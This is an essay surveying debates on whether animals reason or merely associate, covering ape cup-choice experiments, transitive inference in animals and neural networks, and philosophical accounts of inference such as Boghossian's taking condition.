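Lind's model can't imagine outcomes, and in 2025 he and Anna Jon-And argued that no animal except humans can do so through mental simulation, which means running through a possible course of events before acting. Stockholm University's *The difference between human and animal language* summarizes the underlying hypothesis that only humans can recognize and remember the exact order in which things happen. Even after thousands of trials, animals may confuse a red light followed by a green one with the reverse, a distinction people learn within tens of trials. Lind and Jon-And argue that a creature that can't represent an order accurately can't simulate events that depend on it. They attribute the apparent behavioral and neural evidence of simulation in animals to associative learning.

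Jacobs, Persson and Gärdenfors (2025), in *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck*, reply that the evidence for simulation in mammals and birds is overwhelming and that limits on sequence memory matter less than Lind and Jon-And suppose. They cite predictive maps, cognitive control and activity during sleep.

Predictive maps are the weakest evidence here, because a learner with a successor representation can predict where a route leads without simulating each step. The rat brain cells that became active in order along one path and then another are better evidence. Lind and Jon-And are probably right that animals have trouble remembering arbitrary sequences, but the order of places in a familiar maze isn't arbitrary, because it depends on how the corridors connect. An animal could therefore be bad at remembering sequences of colored lights and still be able to think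 through a route in a maze.

### Morgan's canon

Both sides of these disputes usually treat evidence for association as evidence against reasoning, and vice versa. When either could explain what an animal did, many researchers choose association, citing Morgan's canon, the rule that explanations using lower mental processes should be preferred to those using higher ones.

Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, argues that associative learning is always a serious candidate explanation but should not be accepted by default. She illustrates the first point with an experiment by Horner and colleagues on six chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee picked a colored piece of pipe from a bucket. One color brought a slice of banana each for her and the chimpanzee next door, while the other brought a slice only for her. The chimpanzees chose the generous color more often when they had a neighbor, and chose at random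 when they didn't. Horner's team took this as evidence that they were sensitive to the needs of others. But the banana came wrapped in noisy paper. Every chimpanzee heard rustling just before she ate, so the rustling could have become a conditioned reinforcer, and the generous choice produced twice as much of it. An experimenter could test this explanation by wrapping the neighbor's banana in something silent.

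Heyes doesn't conclude that the chimpanzees just liked the noise, because doing so without another experiment would require Morgan's canon, and she finds no good justification for it. Morgan thought a species could evolve a lower faculty without a higher one but not the reverse, but the philosopher Elliott Sober showed that Morgan's own assumptions allow both. Other evolutionary arguments favor the lower process in some species and the higher one in others. For example, large brains need a lot of energy, but some species have them anyway. Simplicity doesn't help much either, because an explanation can be simpler by involving fewer kinds of process, placing less of a burden on memory or being easier to understand. Morgan himself thought that explanations in terms of higher processes were often simpler.

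Buckner's *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'* (2011) defends a modest version of the canon. He argues that scientists should rule out other likely causes, and that conditioning is nearly always a likely cause, since it occurs in sea slugs, in fruit flies and even in a rat's spinal cord after surgeons have cut its connection to the brain. He adds that if a higher process would let an animal do everything a lower one does and more, then an animal that doesn't do more when it should is evidence against the higher process. The pigeons with two boxes are an example. This version of the canon gives experimenters a reason to check for association first, but it doesn't tell them what to believe when they have no such test.

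### Quail that copy only successful birds

Papineau and Heyes raise a more basic doubt in *Rational or associative?*, where they discuss an experiment by Akins and Zentall. Quail watched another quail press a lever with its beak or its foot, and saw it get either food or nothing for this. When the observers had their own turn, those that had seen the other bird get food tended to use the same part of the body as it had, while the rest did not.

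It is natural to say that the observer wanted food and worked out that pecking would produce it. Conditioning doesn't seem able to explain the result, because the observer hadn't pecked and hadn't received anything. It might learn that the sight of pecking goes with the sight of another bird eating, but that isn't a link between its own pecking and its own food. (It is also unclear how a quail knows which of its movements matches what it sees, since pecking feels nothing like watching another bird peck.)

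Papineau and Heyes then find an associative explanation after all. Quail feed in groups, so the sight of another bird eating may have become a conditioned reinforcer. If quail also have some blind tendency to mimic, seeing the other bird eat will reward an observer that begins to copy its pecking.

They propose a devaluation test to separate this from reasoning. The observers would watch the demonstrator get red food with one action and green food with another. Before their own turn, they would eat as much red food as they wanted. Only a bird that had worked out what each action produces should then avoid the action that produces red food.

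But Papineau and Heyes argue that even if the birds did avoid it, association could explain that too. The birds might have linked each action to the food that came with it, and their lack of appetite for red food might then have held back the action linked to that food. A similar mechanism may have stopped the rats from pressing for bad pellets.

It isn't clear what the rational and associative explanations disagree about. Papineau and Heyes consider two ways to distinguish reasoning from association, and neither works. The first is that reasoning uses representations while association is blind. But a quail's link from pecking to food, like the rats' link from pressing to pellets, carries information that combines with the bird's hunger to make it peck, much as a person's belief combines with her desire. The second defines reasoning as thought that can draw any possible inference from its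 information. No real animal reasons by that definition, since every brain can make some inferences and not others. They conclude that researchers should find out exactly which inferences an animal can make instead of asking whether it is rational or associative.

### When association includes a model of causes

In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, Halina reaches a similar conclusion from the most powerful kind of associative learning yet proposed, which Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka call unlimited associative learning. An animal capable of it can link new combinations of sights and actions, even when they are separated in time, and can build on what it has learned before. Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute it to almost all vertebrates and some invertebrates.

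Halina's example is an experiment by Seed and colleagues, who gave eight rooks a clear tube containing food and a trap that would catch the food if a bird moved it the wrong way. Seven learned to get the food out and could then do the same with another tube. Two further tubes had no useful visual cue in common, so no simple rule such as "avoid the black disc" would work for both. Only one rook, Guillem, solved these as well. Seed's team tentatively suggested that he understood how the traps worked.

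Halina argues that unlimited associative learning could explain even Guillem's behavior. In Ginsburg and Jablonka's account, an animal builds an internal model that predicts what it will perceive, and revises the model when the predictions fail. A rook that has handled objects all its life should learn about support and ignore color, because solid things always fall when nothing supports them, while barriers come in all colors. It can then apply what it has learned to a tube it has never seen.

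This seems to be causal reasoning under another name. If a rook has a model of what supports what and uses it to predict where food will go in a new tube, calling the model associative doesn't make the rook any less capable. The contrast between association and reasoning seems to break down because theorists have stretched the word "association", which once meant a bond between a sight and a movement, to cover almost anything an animal could learn from experience. Buckner similarly notes that recent models meet the usual criteria for both association and cognition.

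Halina recommends that researchers compare more than two hypotheses and look at an animal's errors, biases and limits, not that they devise cleverer experiments to rule out unlimited associative learning. Different processes can produce the same success but tend to fail in different ways. Beckers et al., in *Reasoning Versus Association in Animal Cognition*, urge researchers who disagree to work on such questions together.

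### What a defender of the contrast can say

A defender can accept all this and still insist that some associative processes are too limited to count as reasoning. Cook and Fowler's pigeons pushed a box they couldn't stand on, a mistake we would expect if they were following a chain of trained responses, but not if they understood what the box was for. That result was informative even though nobody has a satisfactory definition of "associative".

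The defender can also appeal to the structure of an animal's representations. As Heyes notes, theories of associative learning usually assume that an animal stores something like a copy of what it sensed, such as the sound of rustling paper. On her account, reasoning applies rules to representations that have parts, somewhat as sentences do. A pigeon that could think of flat tops in general as things to stand on could apply that thought to a blue box it had only ever pushed, while a pigeon that had only linked climbing with the sight of one particular box under a banana could not. This difference is real and testable, but some kinds of learning that theorists now call associative may count as reasoning by this standard.

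On the strictest definition of reasoning, the defender can also reply that showing an animal has a link that leads it to the right conclusion doesn't show that it meets the taking condition. Papineau and Heyes doubt that standards of correct reasoning can mark the boundary, because in their view any such standards depend on what the states represent. But the woman who works out that the park gate is locked differs from someone who merely pictures it locked, even if both represent the gate in the same way.

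However, this reply doesn't show that association excludes reasoning. The woman's brain might work by links that strengthen with experience, but if she sees that her two beliefs support her conclusion, she is reasoning regardless of how her brain works.

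## Choosing by elimination and by order: tests of logical inference in animals

Two of the inferences an animal might make are simple enough to test without words. In one, the animal rules out every possibility except the last. In the other, it infers from "A beats B" and "B beats C" that A beats C.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus told of a dog that chased a rabbit to a fork with three paths. The dog sniffed the first two paths, found no scent on either, and ran down the third without sniffing. It looks as if the dog reasoned that the rabbit had taken one of the three paths, but not the first or second, so it must have taken the third. Logicians call this pattern the disjunctive syllogism: A or B, not A, therefore B. Engelmann, Haux and colleagues (2023), in *Do chimpanzees reason logically?*, recount that Chrysippus eventually decided the dog was doing something simpler.

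### Two cups, one of them empty

Call (2004), in *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes*, gave a similar problem to thirty bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. He hid food in one of two cups, then showed the ape the inside of a cup or shook it. As a group, the apes picked the right cup even when he showed them only the empty cup, or shook only the empty cup, which made no sound. When Engelmann and colleagues repeated the visual version with sixteen chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, the animals chose correctly on 95 percent of trials. Schubiger, Fichtel and Mulcahy (2026), in *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring*, list dogs, pigs, goats and African grey parrots among the other animals that have passed some version of the task.

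An ape could pass a two-cup test by avoiding the cup it has seen to be empty and taking the only one left, without expecting food there. Two of Call's later studies count against this explanation. In *Inferences by exclusion in the great apes* (2006), two containers held different foods, and the experimenter took out one food and showed it to the apes. They mostly chose the other container, though they had not seen an empty one. In *The "avoid the empty cup" hypothesis does not explain great apes' responses* (2022), Call hid food in one of two cups behind a barrier while a third cup stood in plain view, then removed one of the two cups. The apes preferred the remaining cup of the pair to the third cup when the removed cup was empty, but this preference weakened when the removed cup held the food.

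The apes evidently had expectations about where the food was. But an ape might think of the food as maybe in A and maybe in B without connecting the two possibilities. Seeing that A is empty would then rule out A but make B seem no more likely than before. The ape would still choose B because it was the only place left, but without concluding that the food must be there.

### Adding more cups

Mody and Carey devised a test with four cups to tell these possibilities apart. The experimenter hides one reward in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, then shows that A is empty. A child who reasons "A or B, not A, therefore B" knows that B holds a reward, while C and D each have an even chance. A child who merely has three possible places left should choose each a third of the time. As Engelmann and colleagues report, children of three and over favored B, while two-and-a-half-year-olds did not,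 although they could pass with two cups. (Gautam and colleagues later found that even children of that age chose B 72 percent of the time.)

Children might choose B more often just because handling cup A draws their attention to that side of the table. Gautam's team therefore added a version in which the experimenter finds the reward in A and takes it away. B must then be empty, so the child should choose from the other pair. Only five-year-olds did so reliably.

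The Ugandan chimpanzees chose B on 48 percent of trials, compared with 29 percent in a control condition where the four cups formed a single group, so nothing singled B out. When the experimenter took food out of A, they moved to the other pair on 85 percent of trials, compared with 75 percent in the control. They did connect the cups within a pair, but an animal that knew where the food was should have chosen B much more often than 48 percent of the time.

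In a simpler task with three cups, the experimenter puts one piece of apple in a cup that stands alone and another in one of two cups that stand together. The chimpanzee only has to prefer a sure thing to an even chance, which requires no elimination. The chimpanzees chose the sure cup 51 percent of the time, so their low score with four cups isn't good evidence that they failed to infer that B held food.

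Engelmann's team proposed an explanation that fits all of this fairly well. The chimpanzee keeps track of a rough location for each piece of food, such as "somewhere in the left pair", and picks one of these locations at random. With three cups, it will choose the lone cup half the time. With four, seeing that A is empty narrows the left location to B, so it will choose B half the time. If the food comes out of A, the left location is eliminated and it will always choose the right side. The predictions are 50, 50 and 100 percent, and the results were 51, 48 and 85. On this account, the chimpanzee works out that the food on the left is in B, and its only mistake is failing to prefer a certain location to an uncertain one.

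Chimpanzees can take into account that a guess might be wrong in a simpler setting. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, hid a grape under one of two cups and let the animal choose a cup. They then lifted the other cup, discarded the grape if it was there, and offered a choice between the original cup and half a grape. Before they lifted the other cup, the chosen cup was worth half a grape on average, the same as the alternative. Afterwards, it was worth a whole grape if the other cup was empty and nothing if the grape had been there.

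If an animal thought that each of two cups might hold a grape but didn't connect the two possibilities, seeing inside one cup would give it no reason to change its mind about the other. In the final version of Jones and Call's test, nine chimpanzees took half a grape instead of their own cup about 13 percent of the time after seeing that the other cup was empty, and about 71 percent after seeing the grape removed from the other cup, averaging their individual rates. In an earlier version, where the other cup was taken away and the half grape put in its place, the group showed no reliable difference. The later result is the best evidence here that chimpanzees treat one cup's contents as bearing on the other's. As Jones and Call acknowledge, though, it doesn't show whether they deduce that the grape must be in their cup or only come to think it more probable.

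It is also unclear how flexibly apes can use this ability. Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, gave the four-cup task to nineteen apes of four species. The best performer was a five-year-old orangutan. When she did the searching herself, she moved to the other pair 90 percent of the time after finding food and 8 percent of the time after finding nothing. The experimenters then mixed in trials with both pieces of food in the same pair, where the correct choice after finding food was to stay with that pair. In these mixed sessions, she and the other successful apes no longer adjusted correctly on the ordinary trials. They may have learned a fixed rule, "switch after a win, stay after a loss", but that wouldn't explain why, as a group, they responded differently on the two kinds of trial. The mixture may instead have been too much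 to keep track of.

In *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?* (2019), Pepperberg and colleagues report that a grey parrot named Griffin passed both the three-cup and four-cup tasks and outperformed five-year-old children. Griffin had spent years learning to use English labels, however, so he is a poor example of an animal without language.

### Elimination without "or" and "not"

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Thinking without Words* (2003) that logical inference in the full sense requires language. Reasoning with "or" and "not" requires considering how the truth of one thought bears on the truth of another, and he thinks a creature can examine its thoughts in this way only by putting them into words. But he allows animals a substitute, which he calls proto-logic. The dog can think of the rabbit as absent from the first path without having to deny the thought that the rabbit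 took it. Absence and presence are contraries, meaning they can't both be true of the same thing in the same place. In place of "or", the dog has something like a conditional: if the rabbit is absent from these two paths, it is present on the third. Bermúdez traces such conditionals to an understanding of cause and effect.

The conditional is the weak point, because a rabbit's absence from two paths doesn't cause it to be on a third. The dog might have learned that a rabbit that isn't in one place will be in another, but it would still have to apply this to three particular paths at a fork it may never have seen.

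Michael Rescorla (a philosopher, not the Robert Rescorla who studied conditioning) offers an alternative in *Chrysippus' Dog as a Case Study in Non-Linguistic Cognition* (2009). Robots navigate with maps that assign a probability to each place where something might be, and he argues that the dog could do the same. Suppose the dog starts with a probability of 1/3 for each path and misses a fresh scent one time in ten. After it smells nothing on the first path, that path keeps a tenth of its weight, so the three are in the ratio 0.1 : 1 : 1. After it smells nothing on the second, the ratio is 0.1 : 0.1 : 1, and the probability of the third path is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. That is high enough for the dog to take the third path if the rabbit is getting away.

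Rescorla's dog assigns a probability to each of the three paths. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the third path gains whatever the other two lose, and the dog needs no mental equivalent of the word "or". This gives Rescorla's account an advantage over Bermúdez's, which needs a separate conditional for each new fork. It also fits the behavior of the chimpanzees that bet on grapes. Neither account explains why chimpanzees with three cups showed no preference between a certain reward and an even chance of one, since both deduction and weighing probabilities should favor the certain reward.

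### Why B beats D

Animals also seem able to work out an order from comparisons of neighboring items. The philosopher Colin Allen, in *Transitive inference in animals*, explains why the usual experiment needs five items. Suppose a pigeon gets food for choosing A over B and B over C. If it then chooses A over C, it may just be picking the item that was always rewarded over one that never was. So experimenters train four pairs: A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Then they present B and D together for the first time. Rats, pigeons and monkeys reliably choose B.

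B is the wrong choice when paired with A and the right one when paired with C. D is likewise wrong with C and right with E. If the pairs come up equally often, B and D are each rewarded in half of their pairings, so a simple count of rewards gives a tie.

One reply is that an item gains some value from the rewarded items it is paired with, which von Fersen and colleagues called value transfer. In a simple example, A has a direct value of 1, B, C and D have 0.5 each, and E has 0. The losing item in each pair gains 0.2 of its partner's direct value. B loses to A, so B is worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7. D loses to C, so D is worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The pigeon would therefore choose B over D without representing any order.

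Allen describes an experiment by Zentall and Sherburne that supports this reply. Pigeons learned to choose A over B and C over D. They always got a reward for choosing A, got one half the time for choosing C, and never got one for choosing B or D. Nothing linked the two pairs into a series, yet the birds tended to choose B over D. Value transfer therefore does happen, at least in pigeons, but it may not explain every choice of B in the five-item task.

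With the numbers above, C also comes to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so C and D tie, even though the animals have learned to choose C over D. Letting each item pass on its total value, including what it has gained, breaks the tie. C is then worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64, and D is worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.628.

This repair looks forced when the series is longer. In a series from A to G, the critical pair is C and E. Their better neighbors, B and D, have the same direct value, so simple transfer gives a tie. If the transfer uses total values instead, E is worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.628 = 0.6256, and C is still worth more, but by only 0.0144. Allen remarks that one could repeat the move until it became implausible, and that people would disagree about when that happens.

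### Experiments that count against value transfer

If experimenters present D with E much more often than with C, choosing D earns far more rewards than choosing B. For example, if D is the right choice in nine of every ten appearances, its direct value is 0.9, and the transfer from C raises it to 1.0, well above B's 0.7. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* cites an experiment of this kind in which the animals kept choosing B.

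Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, gave monkeys a block of trials with only F and G, the last two items of a seven-item list, before teaching them the full list. Choosing F was always rewarded in that block, so F should have started with an inflated value and been chosen over items that ranked above it. But the extra trials did not disrupt the monkeys' learning of the list.

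A third line of evidence comes from brain damage. Dusek and Eichenbaum damaged the hippocampus in rats that had to learn an order of smells. Allen reports that these rats could still learn the separate pairs but, unlike intact rats, did not prefer B to D. If that preference were a by-product of learning the pairs, the rats with damage should have shown it too.

Different species may solve the problem in different ways. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* attributes bees' choices to the strength of their associations. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* finds that an associative model alone can't explain some hens' choices, and suggests that strategies differ between individuals.

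Allen asks whether transitive inference in animals is reasoning or conditioned association, and answers "perhaps 'Both'". He distinguishes an associative mechanism, which links items to choices with various strengths, from a cognitive one, which stores the whole series and uses it to compare any two members. The rats with brain damage suggest that the same animal could have both. Allen also doubts that arbitrary shapes are a fair test. Pigeons may take months to learn four pairs, whereas a baboon may live in a troop of eighty, which contains 3,160 possible pairs. Monkeys also adjust quickly when two animals change rank.

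His example of hens that learn from watching one fight is less convincing. Hens that saw a stranger defeat the bird that dominated them never attacked the stranger, as transitivity requires. But hens that saw the stranger lose to their dominator became much more likely to attack the stranger, even though that loss doesn't show whether the stranger ranks above or below them. Both groups might just fear birds they have seen win and attack birds they have seen lose.

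### How a trained network acquires an order

Neural networks also choose B over D after training on neighboring pairs. *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* (Lippl, Kay and colleagues, 2024) traces this behavior to general features of learning. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) restates and extends the result.

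Suppose a network gives each item a score and compares two items by subtracting the second score from the first. A positive result means the first item wins. Training adjusts the scores until each trained pair gives a difference of 1, as with scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 for A to E. The network has never compared B with D, but it gets 1 − (−1) = 2, a more decisive answer than for any trained pair. This also explains why people and networks often do better with items that are further apart. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) finds the same pattern in a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, after training on neighboring pairs alone.

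Instead of scoring each item separately, a real network could represent each pair as a single unit, like a line in a lookup table, but then it would have no answer for B and D. In Cheng and Lippl's analysis, most networks do some of both. Units that respond to a particular pair help only with pairs from training, so the answer to a new pair comes entirely from the scores. The order emerges without a built-in rule that the relation is transitive, because the network represents the items partly separately and training favors solutions with small connection strengths.

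Such scores also differ from the values in the transfer theory. Once D's score exceeds E's by 1, the prediction error on that pair is zero, so a thousand more trials with D and E do not change D's score. The extra training that should have misled an animal relying on simple values would therefore not cause errors in this network. This means the experiments against value transfer are not evidence against every mechanism that learns from reward. A set of scores is also close to the stored series that Allen counts as cognitive.

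Scores can't represent a circular order, as in rock-paper-scissors. Cheng and Lippl took a series of nine items and added one exception, that F beats D, which makes a loop of D, E and F. A network that uses only scores gives those three items the same rank and gets the exception wrong. A network that also has units for particular pairs can memorize the exception, but this distorts its scores. With some settings, it then makes mistakes about items on either side of the loop. Cheng and Lippl also trained language models further on ordered lists, and the models made the kind of mistakes the theory predicts.

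A person who infers that B beats D from "B beats C" and "C beats D" will see at once, if she learns that D beats C, that she no longer has any reason to rank B above D. If the network gets the same correction and fixes that pair in a single step, sharing the change equally between the two scores, C falls from 0 to −1 and D rises from −1 to 0. B is still at 1, so the network still prefers B to D until further training on B and C brings B down. Experimenters could reverse the middle pair for a monkey and test B against D straight afterward, before it sees B with C again. A monkey that lost its preference immediately would be closer to meeting the taking condition than one that merely had the right order.

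## The parrot that says "red": must a reasoner grasp its reasons as reasons?

A pigeon that prefers B to D and a network that scores B above D both give the right answer. Some philosophers hold that a creature could give right answers all its life without having a reason for any of them. Their usual example is an imaginary parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. A person might make the same sounds on the same occasions. Wanderer points out in *Parrots* that the American philosopher Robert Brandom has several times introduced his account of mind and language by asking how the parrot and the person differ.

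### What the parrot lacks

Brandom takes his answer from Wilfrid Sellars's 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind." As Brandom explains in *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, reporting what one sees takes two abilities. One is a reliable tendency to respond differently to different things. The parrot has this, and so, in a thin sense, does a lump of iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others. The other is the ability to treat the response as a claim, which can serve as a reason for further claims and may itself need reasons. A person who says "That's red" would agree that the thing is colored, would accept "It's scarlet" as a reason for her claim, and wouldn't also call the thing green. The parrot makes none of these connections, so its squawk means nothing to it, even though we can learn something from the squawk, as we can from a thermometer.

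Brandom (2018) says that understanding an utterance means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to that commitment and what is incompatible with it. This knowledge is a practical skill of telling what follows from what, which someone can have without being able to recite rules about color words. It is therefore at least the kind of thing that practice might produce.

Sellars imagined a man called John who works in a tie shop and can tell green ties from blue ones by looking. The shop installs electric lights. John now calls a tie green, takes it outside and finds that it is blue. After several such mistakes, he still feels inclined to say "green" under the lights, but he holds back and says only that the tie *looks* green. He treats the lighting as a reason to distrust his response. A trainer could also get a parrot to squawk "looks green" under electric light. But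 the parrot would only have learned another sound unless the change affected its other behavior, such as whether it still fetched that tie when someone asked for a green one.

For Sellars, to grasp a concept is to master the use of a word, which excludes animals without language. But the skill Brandom describes doesn't obviously require words. In Jones and Call's experiment, chimpanzees usually gave up their own cup after seeing the grape come out of the other one. In practice, they treated the grape's being in one cup as incompatible with its being in the other. Brandom could answer that a concept needs a web of such connections, and nobody has shown that the chimpanzees have more than a few.

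### Inferring and being caused to believe

The philosopher Paul Boghossian starts from inference instead of concepts. In *What is inference?* (2012), he describes waking up, remembering that it rained last night, knowing that if it rained the streets are wet, and concluding that they are wet. The first two beliefs cause the third, but inference must involve more than causation. In a case he borrows from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees his friend Aline, drops his coffee in surprise and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief that he sees Aline helped to cause his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer one from the other.

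That causal chain is roundabout, but Boghossian's next example shows that a direct one isn't enough for inference either. Whenever a habitually depressed man thinks "I am having so much fun", he immediately goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought leads directly to the second, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first.

Following the logician Gottlob Frege, Boghossian says that the depressed man fails the taking condition because he doesn't take his fun to be evidence of suffering. A juror who sees that the evidence supports a guilty verdict, but believes out of spite that the defendant is guilty, meets only half of the condition. The premises don't actually have to support the conclusion, since people also reason badly.

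The condition also explains why a scientist needn't mind being told that her evidence doesn't guarantee her conclusion, while a mathematician who has offered a proof should mind very much, because the two took their premises to bear on their conclusions in different ways. It also explains why nobody of ordinary abilities, however reckless, could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. She could state the axioms and then the theorem, but without the long proof between them she couldn't see the axioms as supporting the theorem.

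It would be very odd for someone to think, "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to believe that." Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, argues that any theory of inference has to explain such oddity, and he prefers this requirement to the taking condition. The oddity is good evidence that people's conclusions are closely tied to their views about what supports them, but it isn't evidence about a creature that can't form such views, because that creature can't have the conflicting thought.

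### A plover and a depressed man

Hilary Kornblith defends a much weaker requirement. A piping plover fakes a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it learns from experience that the animal is harmless. A frog, by contrast, keeps snapping at a rolling lead pellet. Kornblith counts the plover as reasoning because its new and stored information interact according to what they are about.

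Boghossian (2018) replies in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* that the depressed man's thoughts do that too, since the thought of fun in particular leads him to the thought of suffering. This is a fair objection to Kornblith's wording. But the plover's past encounters with the animal do bear on whether it is dangerous, and the bird's behavior changes when those encounters change. The depressed man's fun has no bearing on how much suffering there is. One could therefore strengthen Kornblith's requirement by asking that the transition follow real evidence, and the plover would still meet it.

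Boghossian excludes the plover for another reason. He is interested in inference as something we can hold a thinker responsible for. Nobody deserves blame for digesting badly, because we don't control digestion. He thinks that animals lack the necessary control over their transitions of thought, and that when a machine goes wrong we blame its designers or users. He says he is stipulating which notion of inference matters for his purposes. The stipulation is reasonable in a theory of how people ought to manage their beliefs, but we can't learn from it how much of what happens in a person who infers also happens in a plover.

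### Standing back from one's grounds

Immanuel Kant held that reason depends on the freedom to criticize. Christine Korsgaard, who develops Kant's view, thinks that an animal's perceptions and desires simply move it, whereas a person can stand back and ask whether they give her a reason. Suppose a woman sees a wet pavement and finds herself believing that it rained. She can ask whether a street cleaner has been past. Once she has asked, her inclination to believe in rain can't settle the matter, and she has to decide whether the wet pavement is good evidence.

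Donald Davidson set a stricter requirement, which he applied to belief as well as reasoning. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief. If a man believes that he has a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty, he is surprised. Davidson distinguished this from merely being startled, because the man notices that what he believed was false. To notice that, he needs to understand that beliefs can be true or false, and Davidson thought that creatures gain this understanding only by using language with one another.

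Davidson's argument from surprise moves from being wrong to thinking of oneself as wrong, and that step is doubtful. A dog that finds its bone missing and starts digging a yard to the left has dropped one expectation about the bone and formed another. Both expectations are about the bone, so the dog needn't also think about its own earlier state of mind. Davidson could still refuse to call the dog's state a belief, but he would need a different argument for doing so.

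A better argument for Korsgaard's demand is that standing back makes a practical difference. A creature that can't question its grounds has to wait for bad results to correct it, whereas the woman on the pavement can discard her conclusion before she acts on it, even on grounds she has never met before. Boghossian makes a related point about conclusions that pop into one's head. When a man's light won't go on, it suddenly occurs to him that he must have pulled out a wire when he changed the bulb. Mark Richard suggests that we can hold the man responsible for this belief because he can keep it or reject it, even if he did nothing to reach it. Boghossian replies that to decide whether to keep it, the man must ask whether the evidence supports it, which is explicit reasoning. So a person needs to be able to reason explicitly, but it doesn't follow that the man reached his belief about the wire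 that way.

### The Tortoise's notebook

The taking condition invites an obvious question about what "taking" is. The natural answer is that it is one more belief, such as the belief that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. Lewis Carroll published the classic difficulty for this answer as a comic dialogue, *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise has Achilles write down three statements from a proof by Euclid:

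A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but refuses to accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles asks him to grant that as well, and the Tortoise agrees, provided Achilles writes it down:

C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

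Achilles now expects the Tortoise to accept Z. The Tortoise asks why he must, and Achilles answers that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. But that is a new statement, which the Tortoise might also have failed to accept, so Achilles writes it in the notebook as D. The Tortoise still won't accept Z until Achilles has written down E, that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. Months later the notebook holds a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise says that several million are still to come.

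Adding a premise never helps, because the thinker still has to get from the whole list to Z, and the Tortoise can still ask why that list should lead him there. At some point a thinker has to move from what she accepts to a conclusion without first accepting another premise that the move is allowed. So a reasoner can't differ from the parrot only in having another sentence in her head.

One could keep the linking belief in the background instead of making it a premise. Boghossian objects that a thinker bases her conclusion on a premise but not on a background belief, so the distinction relies on basing, which the theory was supposed to explain. He then considers the idea that a reasoner follows a rule. Suppose a woman's rule is to answer every email as soon as it arrives. To apply it, she apparently has to think that the rule covers all emails, that this is an email, and that she should therefore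 answer it, which is itself an inference. If inferring requires following a rule and following a rule requires inferring, neither can begin.

Boghossian (2012) was inclined to accept rule-following as unanalyzable. Wright (2012) agreed that automatic processes below the level of the person can't satisfy the taking condition, and concluded that we should drop the condition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, argued that such processes can satisfy it. In their view, a thinker implicitly takes her premises to support her conclusion if rules built into her mind's basic design guide her from sentence-like representations of the premises to one of the conclusion. This stops the regress, because a built-in rule works without anyone consulting it, but it makes taking much less demanding than Frege suggested.

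By 2018, Boghossian thought that the regress had a solution. In his view, the thinker finds it obvious, without inferring it, that her premises support her conclusion, and this can guide her with no further inference. He compares her to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right, and who doesn't reason from that intention when the ball arrives. The comparison makes his view more plausible, but it also helps his opponents. The player's intention can control her arm so directly because of years of practice in which good shots won points and bad ones lost them.

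### Children and people in a hurry

Boghossian describes a child, Luke, playing hide-and-seek. Luke sees his friend Drew's bicycle against a tree and thinks that if Drew were behind that tree, he wouldn't have left the bicycle there, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, but he may have no idea what a premise is or what it is for one belief to justify another. Philip Pettit has argued that robots can't reason because they can't ask whether one proposition is consistent with another or follows from it. A strict version of this test would exclude Luke too.

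Most adult inference is quick too. A driver who sees brake lights ahead expects the cars to slow. As Hume pointed out, people make such inferences without consulting any argument. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, accepts that the condition may be coherent, but argues that it can't plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily get by inference.

Boghossian answers that the taking is there but tacit. Someone learning to use a phone follows explicit rules for unlocking it. After a while, she can unlock it while thinking about something else, yet the rules still guide her, and she can recall them when the phone fails to respond. He adds that small children already say "so", and that we tell them not to jump to conclusions. He guesses that they acquire a simple notion of one thing following from another at about age three or four, though he admits he doesn't know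 the research.

The phone example is a poor model for a child's first inferences. The phone's owner knew the rules explicitly before they became tacit, and her ability to recover them is our evidence that they still guide her. A two-year-old who finds the first cup empty and looks under the second has never known any rule explicitly. Our evidence that she tacitly takes the empty cup as a reason to look under the other would be the way she searches, and we would have the same evidence for an ape that searches the same way.

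### Reasons that work in one place

Susan Hurley proposed a lower threshold in *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons* (2003). She argued that an animal can act for reasons of its own without being able to reflect on them. It must be able to pursue one end by different means and use the same means for different ends, and it must be capable of making mistakes. But its reasons may work only in certain settings, which Hurley called islands of practical rationality. Brandom requires a speaker to be able to use a claim as a premise wherever it is relevant, which Hurley thought was a good requirement for having concepts but too strong for having a reason to act.

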